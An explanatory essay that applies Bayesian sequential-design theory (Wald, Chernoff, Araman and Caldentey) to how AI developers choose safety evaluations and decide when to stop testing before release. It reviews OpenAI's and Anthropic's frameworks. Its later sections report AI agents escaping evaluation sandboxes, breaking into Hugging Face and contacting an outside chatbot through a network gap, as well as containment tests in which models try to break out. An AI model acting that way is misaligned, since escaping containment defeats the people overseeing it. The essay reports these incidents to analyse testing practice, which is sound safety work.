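# Choosing the next safety evaluation and deciding when to stop testing before release: what carries over from Bayesian sequential design

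## What must a developer decide before release, and why are the decisions tied together?

Sequential design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with evidence gathered one piece at a time, when gathering each piece takes resources. After each result, the experimenter can stop and act on what she knows or run another experiment. If several kinds of experiment are available, she also has to choose which to run. Abraham Wald and others developed the theory in the 1940s. Factory inspection was an early use, and statisticians have since applied the theory to clinical trials, computerised exams and market research.

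An AI developer faces the same kind of problem before it releases a model. It runs evaluations, which are tests or suites of test questions meant to show whether the model has a dangerous ability or tendency. At some point it has to stop testing and decide whether to release the model. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe this as a choice between testing further, which takes time and resources, and deploying with some failures still undiscovered.

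*Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) points out that if tests were free, the developer would run them all, but testing takes money and time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each, repeated five times, which takes a million calls to the model. A single task in some agentic benchmarks, where the model works through many steps with tools, uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Slow evaluations also leave less time for fixing problems and thinking about the results.

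### Belief and evidence

In the simplest version of the problem, the model is either dangerous or safe, and the developer can release it or withhold it. The developer's belief is the probability it currently assigns to the model being dangerous. Suppose this belief starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

One of the evaluations on hand is a task suite. A safe model gets through it without showing the dangerous ability 80% of the time, a dangerous model 40% of the time. Call that a clean result. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe, so for a clean result it is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the ability does show up, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Bayes' rule has a convenient form in odds:

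odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

One clean result therefore moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:6, a belief of about 14%. If the ability had shown up, the odds would have become even and the belief 50%. The developer multiplies the ratios together for a run of results, so two clean results give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, odds of 1:12 and a belief just under 8%. This works only if the results are independent given the truth. Among dangerous models, a clean first result must not make a clean second result any more likely.

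A stopping rule uses the results so far to determine whether to end testing and make the release decision. For example, a developer might stop when the belief is below 8% or above 60%. Under this rule, one clean result is not enough to end testing, but two in a row are.

Sensible limits depend on the stakes. Suppose releasing a safe model has a value of 1, releasing a dangerous one has a value of −9, and withholding either has a value of 0. If the developer believes the model is dangerous with probability p, the expected value of release is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. A developer that had to decide immediately would release the model if p were below 10% and withhold it if p were above 10%.

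### Wald's test: one kind of experiment

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) treats the case in which the only choice is when to stop. His procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running product of likelihood ratios and continues sampling while the product stays between two limits. The belief rises and falls with that product, so a Bayesian can state the rule more simply as sampling until the belief leaves an interval. This interval is the continuation region, the range of beliefs in which further testing is worthwhile.

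QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* works through an example that assigns a loss of 25 to each wrong verdict and 1.25 to each observation. The best rule is to continue while the belief is between 0.256 and 0.794, and these limits don't change with the number of observations. In simulations that start from a belief of 0.5, with the first of the two hypotheses true, the procedure takes 2.82 observations on average and reaches the right verdict 80% of the time.

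The interval has this shape because an observation costs the same at every belief but helps more at some than at others. Another observation is unlikely to change the verdict when the belief is near 0 or 1, but it can help more in the middle, where a verdict is close to a coin toss. A higher cost per observation leads to earlier stopping and more mistakes. In this example, the interval is empty if each observation costs 12.5 or more, and it is then best to decide at once.

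Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no procedure with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving over a sample of fixed size when evidence accumulates continuously as a noisy signal. With equal limits on the two kinds of error, the saving is between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both limits are 5%. The guarantee is weaker when the limits differ, and if both are very small and very unequal, the saving can shrink towards nothing under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test. This should worry a developer that fears releasing a dangerous model far more than a needless delay, because it would want unequal limits.

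The proof of optimality also requires conditions that a factory inspector can meet more easily than an AI developer. There must be exactly two hypotheses, and the tester must know the probability of each result under each one. Every observation must come from the same experiment and use the same amount of resources, and the observations must be independent given which hypothesis is true.

### A menu of tests

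A developer has many evaluations to choose from, and Wald's test does not help it pick one. In a 1951 address, *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins argued that sequential methods had freed statisticians from fixing the sample size in advance, but that most practical problems involve more than one population, so the statistician must also decide which to sample next. He credited Wald's 1950 book with stating this problem in full generality, but added that explicit recipes for cases of practical interest did not yet exist.

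The general method is to reason backwards from the end. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, had already used it for an experimenter who at each stage either acts or pays to go on sampling. It later became known as dynamic programming. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, write out the equation for a menu of tests, in terms of losses and with every test costing one unit. In terms of payoffs, with a separate cost for each test, and for the two hypotheses used here, it becomes:

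V(p) = max { G(p), maxₑ [ E V(pₑ) − cₑ ] }

Here p is the current belief and G(p) is the payoff from deciding now, which in the example above is the larger of 1 − 10p and zero. A test on the menu is e, its cost is cₑ, and pₑ is the belief after its result, which is uncertain until the test has run. E is the average over possible results. V is the value function, the expected payoff from a given belief onward if every later decision is the best one available. The value of a belief is the larger of two amounts: the payoff from deciding now, and the expected value of the belief after the best test minus that test's cost.

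V appears on both sides of the equation, so the developer cannot solve for it directly but can compute it in stages. With no tests left, V equals G. Substituting G for V on the right-hand side gives the value with one test left, substituting that result gives the value with two left, and so on until the values converge.

These stages also show why the choice of test and the decision to stop are tied together. Suppose the developer has, besides the task suite, a strict audit that gives a clean result for 10% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones. Each test costs 0.01, and the developer again starts with a 25% belief that the model is dangerous. Of 400 models in this position, 100 would be dangerous and 300 safe.

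If time allows only one test, the suite is useless. Even a clean result leaves the developer's belief that the model is dangerous at 14%, above the 10% limit for release, so the developer withholds the model either way. Only 32 of the 400 models tested get a clean audit, but just 2 of those are dangerous, so a clean audit lowers the belief to about 6%. Releasing all 32 earns 30 − 18 = 12 units, or 0.03 per model tested.

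The developer can now run two tests, with a fresh version of the suite available for the second. If it runs the suite both times and releases only the models with two clean results, it releases 192 safe models and 16 dangerous ones. This yields 192 − 144 = 48 units, or 0.12 per model. Starting with the audit and following it with whichever test is then best yields only about 0.065 per model.

| Tests left | Payoff if the audit comes first | Payoff if the suite comes first |
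|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two | 0.065 | 0.12 |

The payoffs in the table are per model and leave out the cost of testing, which is at most 0.02 and does not change the ranking. The tests are the same in both rows, but the value of the belief that a test leads to is different. A belief of 14% is worth nothing if no test follows, because the developer will withhold the model. If one more test follows, that belief is worth about 0.16 after costs, because a second clean suite would make release worthwhile. The best test therefore depends on when testing will stop, since that determines the value of the resulting belief.

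*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) makes both points about a different problem, repairing faulty procedures. A test has no value if the same action is best after every possible result, but several tests can be useful together even when none is worth running alone. A developer that always picks the test with the greatest immediate benefit would never start on the pair of suites.

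The best test can also change as the belief changes. *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems* (Araman and Caldentey, 2021) solves an example with four possible final actions and nine experiments, each with two outcomes. One experiment is best for beliefs between 0.45 and 0.51, and another is best between 0.51 and 0.61. Whether testing is worth continuing also depends on which tests would come next. For this reason, *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) treats choosing tests and deciding when to stop as a single problem.

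A developer can sometimes compare two tests without the value function V. Araman and Caldentey show that if two tests have equal cost and two outcomes each, and both likelihood ratios of one lie between those of the other, the developer can drop the first test whatever happens later. For example, a test with ratios of 0.3 and 1.08 can be dropped in favor of one with 0.2 and 1.2. This rule often doesn't apply. The audit's ratios are 0.2 and 1.09 and the suite's are 0.5 and 3, so neither pair lies within the other, and the developer needs V to rank them.

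### Separation

Separation is the property that the best next test can be found without knowing when testing will stop. Araman and Caldentey call it decoupling and state it for any stopping set, which is the set of beliefs at which testing ends. Whichever set is chosen, the same rule for choosing tests is best. Separation fails in the example of the audit and the suite, because the best first test when the deadline allows only one test differs from the best first test when it allows two.

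Separation means only that the developer can choose the test before settling the stopping rule. The rule still depends on the test chosen. A developer with a weak or expensive test should stop testing sooner than one with a strong, inexpensive test, just as a higher cost per observation leads to earlier stopping in QuantEcon's example. Once the test is chosen, the developer faces a stopping problem much like Wald's, with a known source of evidence.

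Separation also differs from a better-known fact about Bayesian statistics, which *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) calls the irrelevance of the stopping rule. That fact concerns the final decision. If the evidence puts the belief at 5%, release is the right choice whether the tester had planned to stop there or ran out of money. This fact does not help the tester choose which test to run next.

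If separation held for safety testing, it would make a developer's work a good deal easier. It could settle the order of its evaluations first and argue about the threshold for release afterwards. Herman Chernoff's procedure of 1959, which comes close to the best possible when tests are cheap relative to mistakes, already picks each experiment from the results so far, with no stopping region to compute first. Araman and Caldentey prove separation itself in a diffusion limit, the approximation reached when tests become very frequent and each one tells very little. The question is whether their result carries over to the evaluations that developers actually run, and it depends on four assumptions:

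- Each test carries little information. In the diffusion limit every likelihood ratio approaches 1. An evaluation in which a model carries out a dangerous task from start to finish is nothing like that.
- All tests cost the same. In Araman and Caldentey's model the experiments are free and only delay hurts, at the same rate whichever experiment is running. A single question to a model and an agentic task worth hundreds of dollars do not fit that description.
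- There are two hypotheses. Real models can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another, or dangerous to different degrees.
- Results are independent once the truth is given. If poor prompting hides an ability in one evaluation, it may well hide the same ability in the next, and a developer that multiplies the likelihood ratios will then be far too confident that the model is safe.

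## How do developers order their safety tests now, and what ends testing?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. With a major release they also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to these documents, developers usually run automated tests first, then turn to human experts, at much greater expense, if those tests cannot rule a danger out. The documents are vaguer about what ends testing. People inside the company decide by weighing the evidence, and they publish no formula for doing so.

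*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements these policies share. The commitments are to test before deployment, during training or after deployment. They specify when a developer has to test, but not how much testing is enough.

### Automated tests as a screen

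OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, gives the clearest description of the order of tests. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. For most of these, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. For example, a model in the second cyber tier can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while one in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a new tier.

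Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on the model that measure proxies for the danger, having decided in advance which scores would suggest a new tier. A low score can help rule the danger out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI also weighs evidence that could confirm or correct it. This evidence includes red-teaming, in which human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, advice from specialists, and evaluations by outside organisations, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. OpenAI then makes “a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence”, taking into account how sound the evaluations were.

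An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might work in this order. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones score above the line. A score below the line then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07, and lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 25% to about 2%. With the payoffs used earlier, release is worthwhile below 10%, so the developer can stop testing. A score above the line has a ratio of about 3.2 and raises the probability to 51%. If testing ended there, the developer would have to withhold the model, but almost half of these models are safe, and a more reliable test could identify many of the safe ones. Of 400 models, 100 of them dangerous, 185 would score above the line, and the developer would pay for the expensive test only on those.

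OpenAI's framework puts cheap tests first but doesn't give a number for how strong the evidence for release must be. That is safe if the best order doesn't depend on how much evidence is required. Otherwise, putting cheap tests first is only a rule of thumb.

The screen also relies heavily on the 95%. If testers fail to bring out a dangerous model's ability, the model scores low and leaves the process at the stage that uses the fewest resources. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI accepts that better elicitation, or better software around the model, may later reveal more, so it treats the result of a one-time attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do. This makes a low score weak grounds for ruling out a danger, so OpenAI adds a safety margin. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct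 evidence of a crossing, because it could not rule one out.

This precaution can also end testing. Once a developer has decided to apply the stronger safeguards, another test is worth running only if a good result would persuade it to lift them or a bad result would persuade it to take further precautions.

OpenAI relies much less on this sequence for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release deals with many of these risks, such as influence campaigns, better than evaluations before release.

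### The sequence for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI ran out of cheap tests. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities during development and before deployment under its *Preparedness Framework*, and Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, sets out the evidence.

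Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the material, so it built its own version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

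Experts then led assessments in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the threshold.

The perfect score on the first benchmark couldn't show how far the model's ability extended beyond the test, and contamination made even that score doubtful. The reason for paying for a new test was a defect in the old one, which a simple rule such as “if the score is high, call the experts” would not have caught.

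OpenAI also acted before it reached its verdict. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When it judged that Astra might be Critical, it tightened security further. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and announced its verdict on 1 September. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It says this was to strengthen and test protections, so the delay had much more to do with safeguards than with what Astra could do.

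OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI's policy for that level is to “halt further development” until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Before the release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections and decided that they were sufficient. It at first limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

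### Anthropic's trial with human experts

Human trials take far more time than benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card's results from a trial in which experts worked with Mythos on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

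Each of the two scenarios had 16 participants, who had 16 hours for the task, so the trial took up to 512 hours of experts' time before anyone graded the reports. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in time without Mythos. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos often overestimated how new its ideas were.

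Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic should have said what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it. He describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

Equal groups of 16 suggest that Anthropic chose the size of the trial beforehand. If so, the trial ended when the last participant finished, however clear the answer was by then. Under a sequential design like Wald's, Anthropic would have graded a few reports first and recruited more experts only if the answer was still in doubt. The saving might be modest, because experts can work in parallel and grading in batches adds delay.

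An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main safety framework, came closer to a rule for ending assessment. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model whose abilities were “sufficiently far away” from the thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if it had put the stronger safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need still more. Deciding whether a model was “sufficiently far away” still required a lot of judgment.

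Anthropic has since moved away from fixed conditions. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 2 April, has a long chapter on the timing, contents and outside review of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new version and writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

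Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how little of a safety argument may come from tests of the model in question. One of its central claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with four further claims. Three concern its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, and the way it trained these models. Only the fourth rests on an assessment of the models themselves. In Bayesian terms, the first three mostly set the prior, which is how probable such misalignment seems before testing starts. If the prior is already low, a short round of testing may be enough to justify release, and a mistake in the prior could do more damage than a mistake in any single test.

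### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI's account in detail.

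| Stage | Main tests | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated training environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Before entry: tests for particular failures, such as getting round security limits, and replays of past coding work | Alignment training, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Before entry: more alignment and safety evaluations, automated attacks on the most advanced models, outside testing of the most capable ones, and a review of alerts from staff use | Alignment training, misuse filters and investigations after the fact |

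Tests in the research stage mostly concern the model's containment. OpenAI says that at this point it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

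The second review is an important change because staff use exposes OpenAI itself to risk. 日本時事新聞 reports that during staff use a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate" before wider internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a period of restricted use came first and that OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not yet meet the new safeguards.

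In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying tasks is much less dangerous than giving the model real access, and the tasks are ones that staff actually wanted done. Staff then use the model, which provides evidence that the simulation can't, including alerts that OpenAI reviews before public release. A developer gathering evidence this way has to limit its exposure to the model's behaviour as well as its spending.

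OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers a similar range of methods, from fixed tests for known risks, through monitoring and simulated deployment, to adversarial auditing, in which auditors actively look for failures. These methods can run at the same time. Monitoring runs during training and again during staff use, so the next step is often several tests at once.

Developers sometimes stop testing because it has become dangerous. 日本時事新聞 describes two such cases. In July, models in an internal cyber evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Then on 20 September, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network's address system. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half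 hours. It suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In the previous section's model, a test uses only time or money, but testing a very capable model also risks doing harm.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. For the purposes of EU law, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees the risks. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Including those conditions in a stopping decision is useful because the company then knows when to start testing again.

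Outside evaluators have no veto in this arrangement. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" ask independent experts to evaluate a model, test its safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group. The system card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 has sections on METR's view of the model's abilities and on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic makes the decision about thresholds.

The form of outside testing is changing, though. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that also cover disputes and publication. This should make them less dependent on a short period of access just before a launch, but how much less will depend on whether they can examine a model while there is still time to postpone its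 release.

### Legal duties on timing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary commitment, but according to Fortune, the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind. Developers can meet such duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the code's safety requirements, and it also serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires.

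Several of the commitments apply after release. OpenAI documents its risk assessment of each covered model in a report. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

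More training may materially change what a model can do, a new use may make it riskier, or a serious incident may occur. If OpenAI then has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer stands, it completes a new risk assessment and updates the report early. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated version, to find out whether that version needs more safeguards or a new report.

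These rules depend on both evidence and the calendar. An incident is a reason to look again because it has changed the belief. The six-month check is due even if nothing has happened, and the second exception lets OpenAI skip an update to the current model's report because of the date of the next release. None of the rules specifies how long OpenAI should test before the first release.

### The date or the evidence

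Evidence can postpone a release. OpenAI held Astra back for weeks once it suspected the model had a Critical level of ability, and the two pauses in training show that the company will sometimes accept delays across several projects. OpenAI was therefore not testing only until a fixed date.

It is harder to tell how much the schedule contributed. OpenAI does not say when its evaluations of Astra began and ended or what they cost. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum testing period or testing budget. Outsiders can see that safeguards delayed Astra but can't tell whether OpenAI would have found another month of testing worthwhile.

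Evaluation continued after the release. According to the change log of Astra's system card, on 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. On 22 September, it corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration, and reported Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations. None of these changes reversed the decision to release, but they suggest that there was still something useful to learn on 3 September.

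Competition and frequent upgrades also put pressure on developers to test quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and version 5.2 followed 69 days later. Testing of the new version could have begun before the old one came out, so the 69 days don't show how long testing took. Still, if a company releases a model every couple of months, an extra three weeks of human trials would take up a large part of the time between releases.

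OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains neither an explicit stopping rule nor a value-of-information calculation, and no other developer's published framework is known to contain either. OpenAI does have some of the inputs they would need. It sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but not when to stop testing. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not compare these estimates with the cost of another test or the chance that another test would change the decision.

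The standard for safeguards is even less definite. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a literature search of developers' frameworks, METR's comparison, the EU code and other documents. The writer found numbers fixed in advance for the level of ability that should force a company to act, but none for how good a safeguard must be. This is the more important gap for a model like Astra, because by the end OpenAI had accepted that the model had the ability, and release depended on the safeguards.

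A value-of-information calculation for Anthropic's expert trial would require someone to state which results would put the model over the threshold, estimate how likely those results were before the trial, and weigh the benefit of catching a dangerous model against perhaps 512 hours of expert work. Anthropic has not published which results would put the model over the threshold, so nobody outside the company can do the rest of the calculation. If no plausible result would have crossed the threshold, the trial could not have affected this decision, though it was still a way to track progress from one model to the next.

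## What does Chernoff's 1959 method separate?

Chernoff's 1959 paper, reprinted as *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992), begins with a scientist who knows little about a phenomenon. The scientist runs tentative experiments, uses the results to design more informative ones, and stops when the evidence seems sufficient. In Chernoff's method, the rule for choosing the next experiment does not depend on what an experiment costs or how much evidence the scientist will require before stopping. This is an early form of separation between choosing experiments and deciding when to stop, but it is only approximate and depends on testing going on for a long time.

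Chernoff's method assumes finitely many hypotheses, one of which is true, and a set of experiments that the scientist can repeat at will. The probability of each result under each hypothesis is known, and results are independent given the truth. Every observation costs the same amount, c. Chernoff studied what happens as c shrinks towards zero while the cost of a mistake stays fixed, so that a mistake costs far more than an observation. Naghshvar and Javidi instead set the cost of an observation at 1 and the penalty for a wrong verdict at L, and show that their problem is the same as Chernoff's if L = 1/c.

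The examples below use c = 0.001. This is close to the ratio of 1/900 in the earlier payoffs, where the loss was 0.01 for running a test and 9 for releasing a dangerous model.

### How fast a test separates two hypotheses

If the developer takes logarithms of the likelihood ratios, it can add them instead of multiplying, so each result raises or lowers a running total. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount that one result adds in favour of the true hypothesis. If a result y has probability p(y) under the true hypothesis and q(y) under a rival, the divergence is

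D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible results and the logarithms here are natural ones.

Suppose a developer has two tests. The first gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. A right answer adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the evidence for the truth, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. Each run therefore adds, on average, 0.75 × log 3 − 0.25 × log 3 = 0.549.

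The second is close to a proof test. It might be an attempt at a complete dangerous task, which a dangerous model manages 40% of the time and a safe one 1%. If the model is dangerous, a success adds log 40, or 3.69, to the evidence for danger and a failure subtracts 0.50, so the average gain is 0.4 × 3.69 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 1.175. If the model is safe, almost every attempt fails and adds 0.50 to the evidence for safety, but the rare success subtracts 3.69, so the average gain is 0.459.

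| Test | Divergence if the model is dangerous | Divergence if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Near-proof | 1.175 | 0.459 |

The best test thus depends on the truth, which the developer doesn't know.

### The procedure

Chernoff's answer is to act as if the hypothesis that currently fits best were true. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, set out the procedure for any finite number of hypotheses:

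1. Find the hypothesis under which the results so far are most probable. Call it the leader.
2. Choose the experiment that best separates the leader from whichever rival is hardest to tell apart from it.
3. Stop when the leader's log-likelihood is ahead of its closest rival's by at least log(1/c), and accept the leader.

With only two hypotheses, the developer can do the second step by reading the table. The developer runs the symmetric test while the model looks safe and the near-proof test while it looks dangerous. At c = 0.001, the required lead is log 1,000, or 6.91. Reaching it takes about 12.6 tests (6.91/0.549) if the model is safe and about 5.9 (6.91/1.175) if it is dangerous.

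With more hypotheses, the best choice may be random. Suppose a model is either safe, dangerous in biology or dangerous in cybersecurity. A biology test has a divergence of 0.6 between a safe model and one that is dangerous in biology, but shows nothing about cybersecurity. A cyber test has a divergence of 0.3 for its own danger and shows nothing about biology. If the model looks safe, running the stronger test every time would never rule out the cyber danger. The developer does best to choose the cyber test with probability 2/3 and the biology test with probability 1/3, because evidence against each danger then grows at the same average rate, 0.2 per test. In general, if q(e) is the probability of running experiment e, the second step is to find

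max over q of min over rivals j of Σ q(e) Dₑ(leader‖j)

The result is the rate at which evidence builds up for the leading hypothesis over the rival that is hardest to rule out, assuming the leading hypothesis is true. In this example the rate is 0.2 per test, so confirming that a safe model is safe takes about 35 tests.

### Where the cost appears

Let I be this speed for the true hypothesis. Chernoff proved that as c approaches zero, the expected total cost of the procedure, including the cost of mistakes, approaches c log(1/c)/I. Almost all of this is the cost of testing, because the probability of a mistake is only of order c. In his review *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) states that the procedure is optimal in the sense that any procedure that does better under one hypothesis must do worse by an order of magnitude under another.

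The selection rule in the second step does not depend on c. The developer needs about log(1/c)/D tests to build a lead of log(1/c), and choosing the test with the largest D minimizes that number whatever lead is required. A smaller c makes the campaign longer but doesn't change the ranking of the tests.

The developer can also change the standard of evidence without changing how tests are chosen. Nitinawarat and colleagues give a version with a separate hard limit on the risk of each wrong verdict. Suppose the model initially has a 25% probability of being dangerous, and the developer will accept a 0.1% risk that it is dangerous and passes as safe, and a 1% risk that it is safe and fails as dangerous. Their rule requires evidence favouring safety by a factor of 0.25/0.001 = 250 for a pass, and evidence favouring danger by a factor of 0.75/0.01 = 75 for a fail. The campaign then takes about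 10 tests for a safe model and 3.7 for a dangerous one. The developer still runs the symmetric test while the model looks safe and the near-proof test while it looks dangerous. The method remains close to optimal as the limits shrink, provided their ratio stays bounded.

This is weaker than the separation Araman and Caldentey prove in their diffusion limit, which holds for any set of beliefs at which testing ends. Chernoff's result holds only when the end of testing is far away. The earlier example shows why. The task suite's divergence is 0.33 if the model is safe and 0.38 if it is dangerous, while the strict audit's is 0.08 and 0.05, so Chernoff's rule is always to run the suite. With two tests left, the developer should indeed start with the suite, but with only one left, the developer should run the audit.

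Chernoff's method also has the developer keep testing at levels of confidence where most people would have stopped. With even odds at the start, a lead of 6.91 means 99.9% confidence. Araman and Caldentey contrast this with their own setting, in which the experimenter keeps testing only while unsure. When mistakes are extremely serious, most of the testing takes place after one hypothesis is well ahead, which is why a rule that assumes the leading hypothesis is true can do so well.

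### Poor choices at the start

The leading hypothesis after two or three results may well be wrong. If a dangerous model looks safe at first, the developer in the example runs the symmetric test and learns less than half as fast as with the near-proof test. Chernoff considers it a shortcoming that the method gives an estimate based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many. He also calls the approach very coarse for samples of moderate size.

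Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, call the problem "initial bungling" and measure how much it matters. In one simulation, they looked for the one coin in a group that landed heads 45% of the time instead of 50%, and stopped when the leading hypothesis was 99 times as likely as its nearest rival. Chernoff's formula gives about 918 flips however many coins there are, because in a long experiment the method mostly flips the suspected coin.

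| Coins | Flips by Chernoff's formula | Average flips with Chernoff's rule | Average flips choosing coins at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 918 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 918 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 918 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

The formula becomes much less accurate as the number of coins grows, because a larger share of the flips goes into finding a plausible suspect. Choosing by Chernoff's rule still takes far fewer flips than choosing at random, and the difference grows with the number of coins. So even where the rule works well for choosing what to test, the formula gives a poor estimate of how long testing will take.

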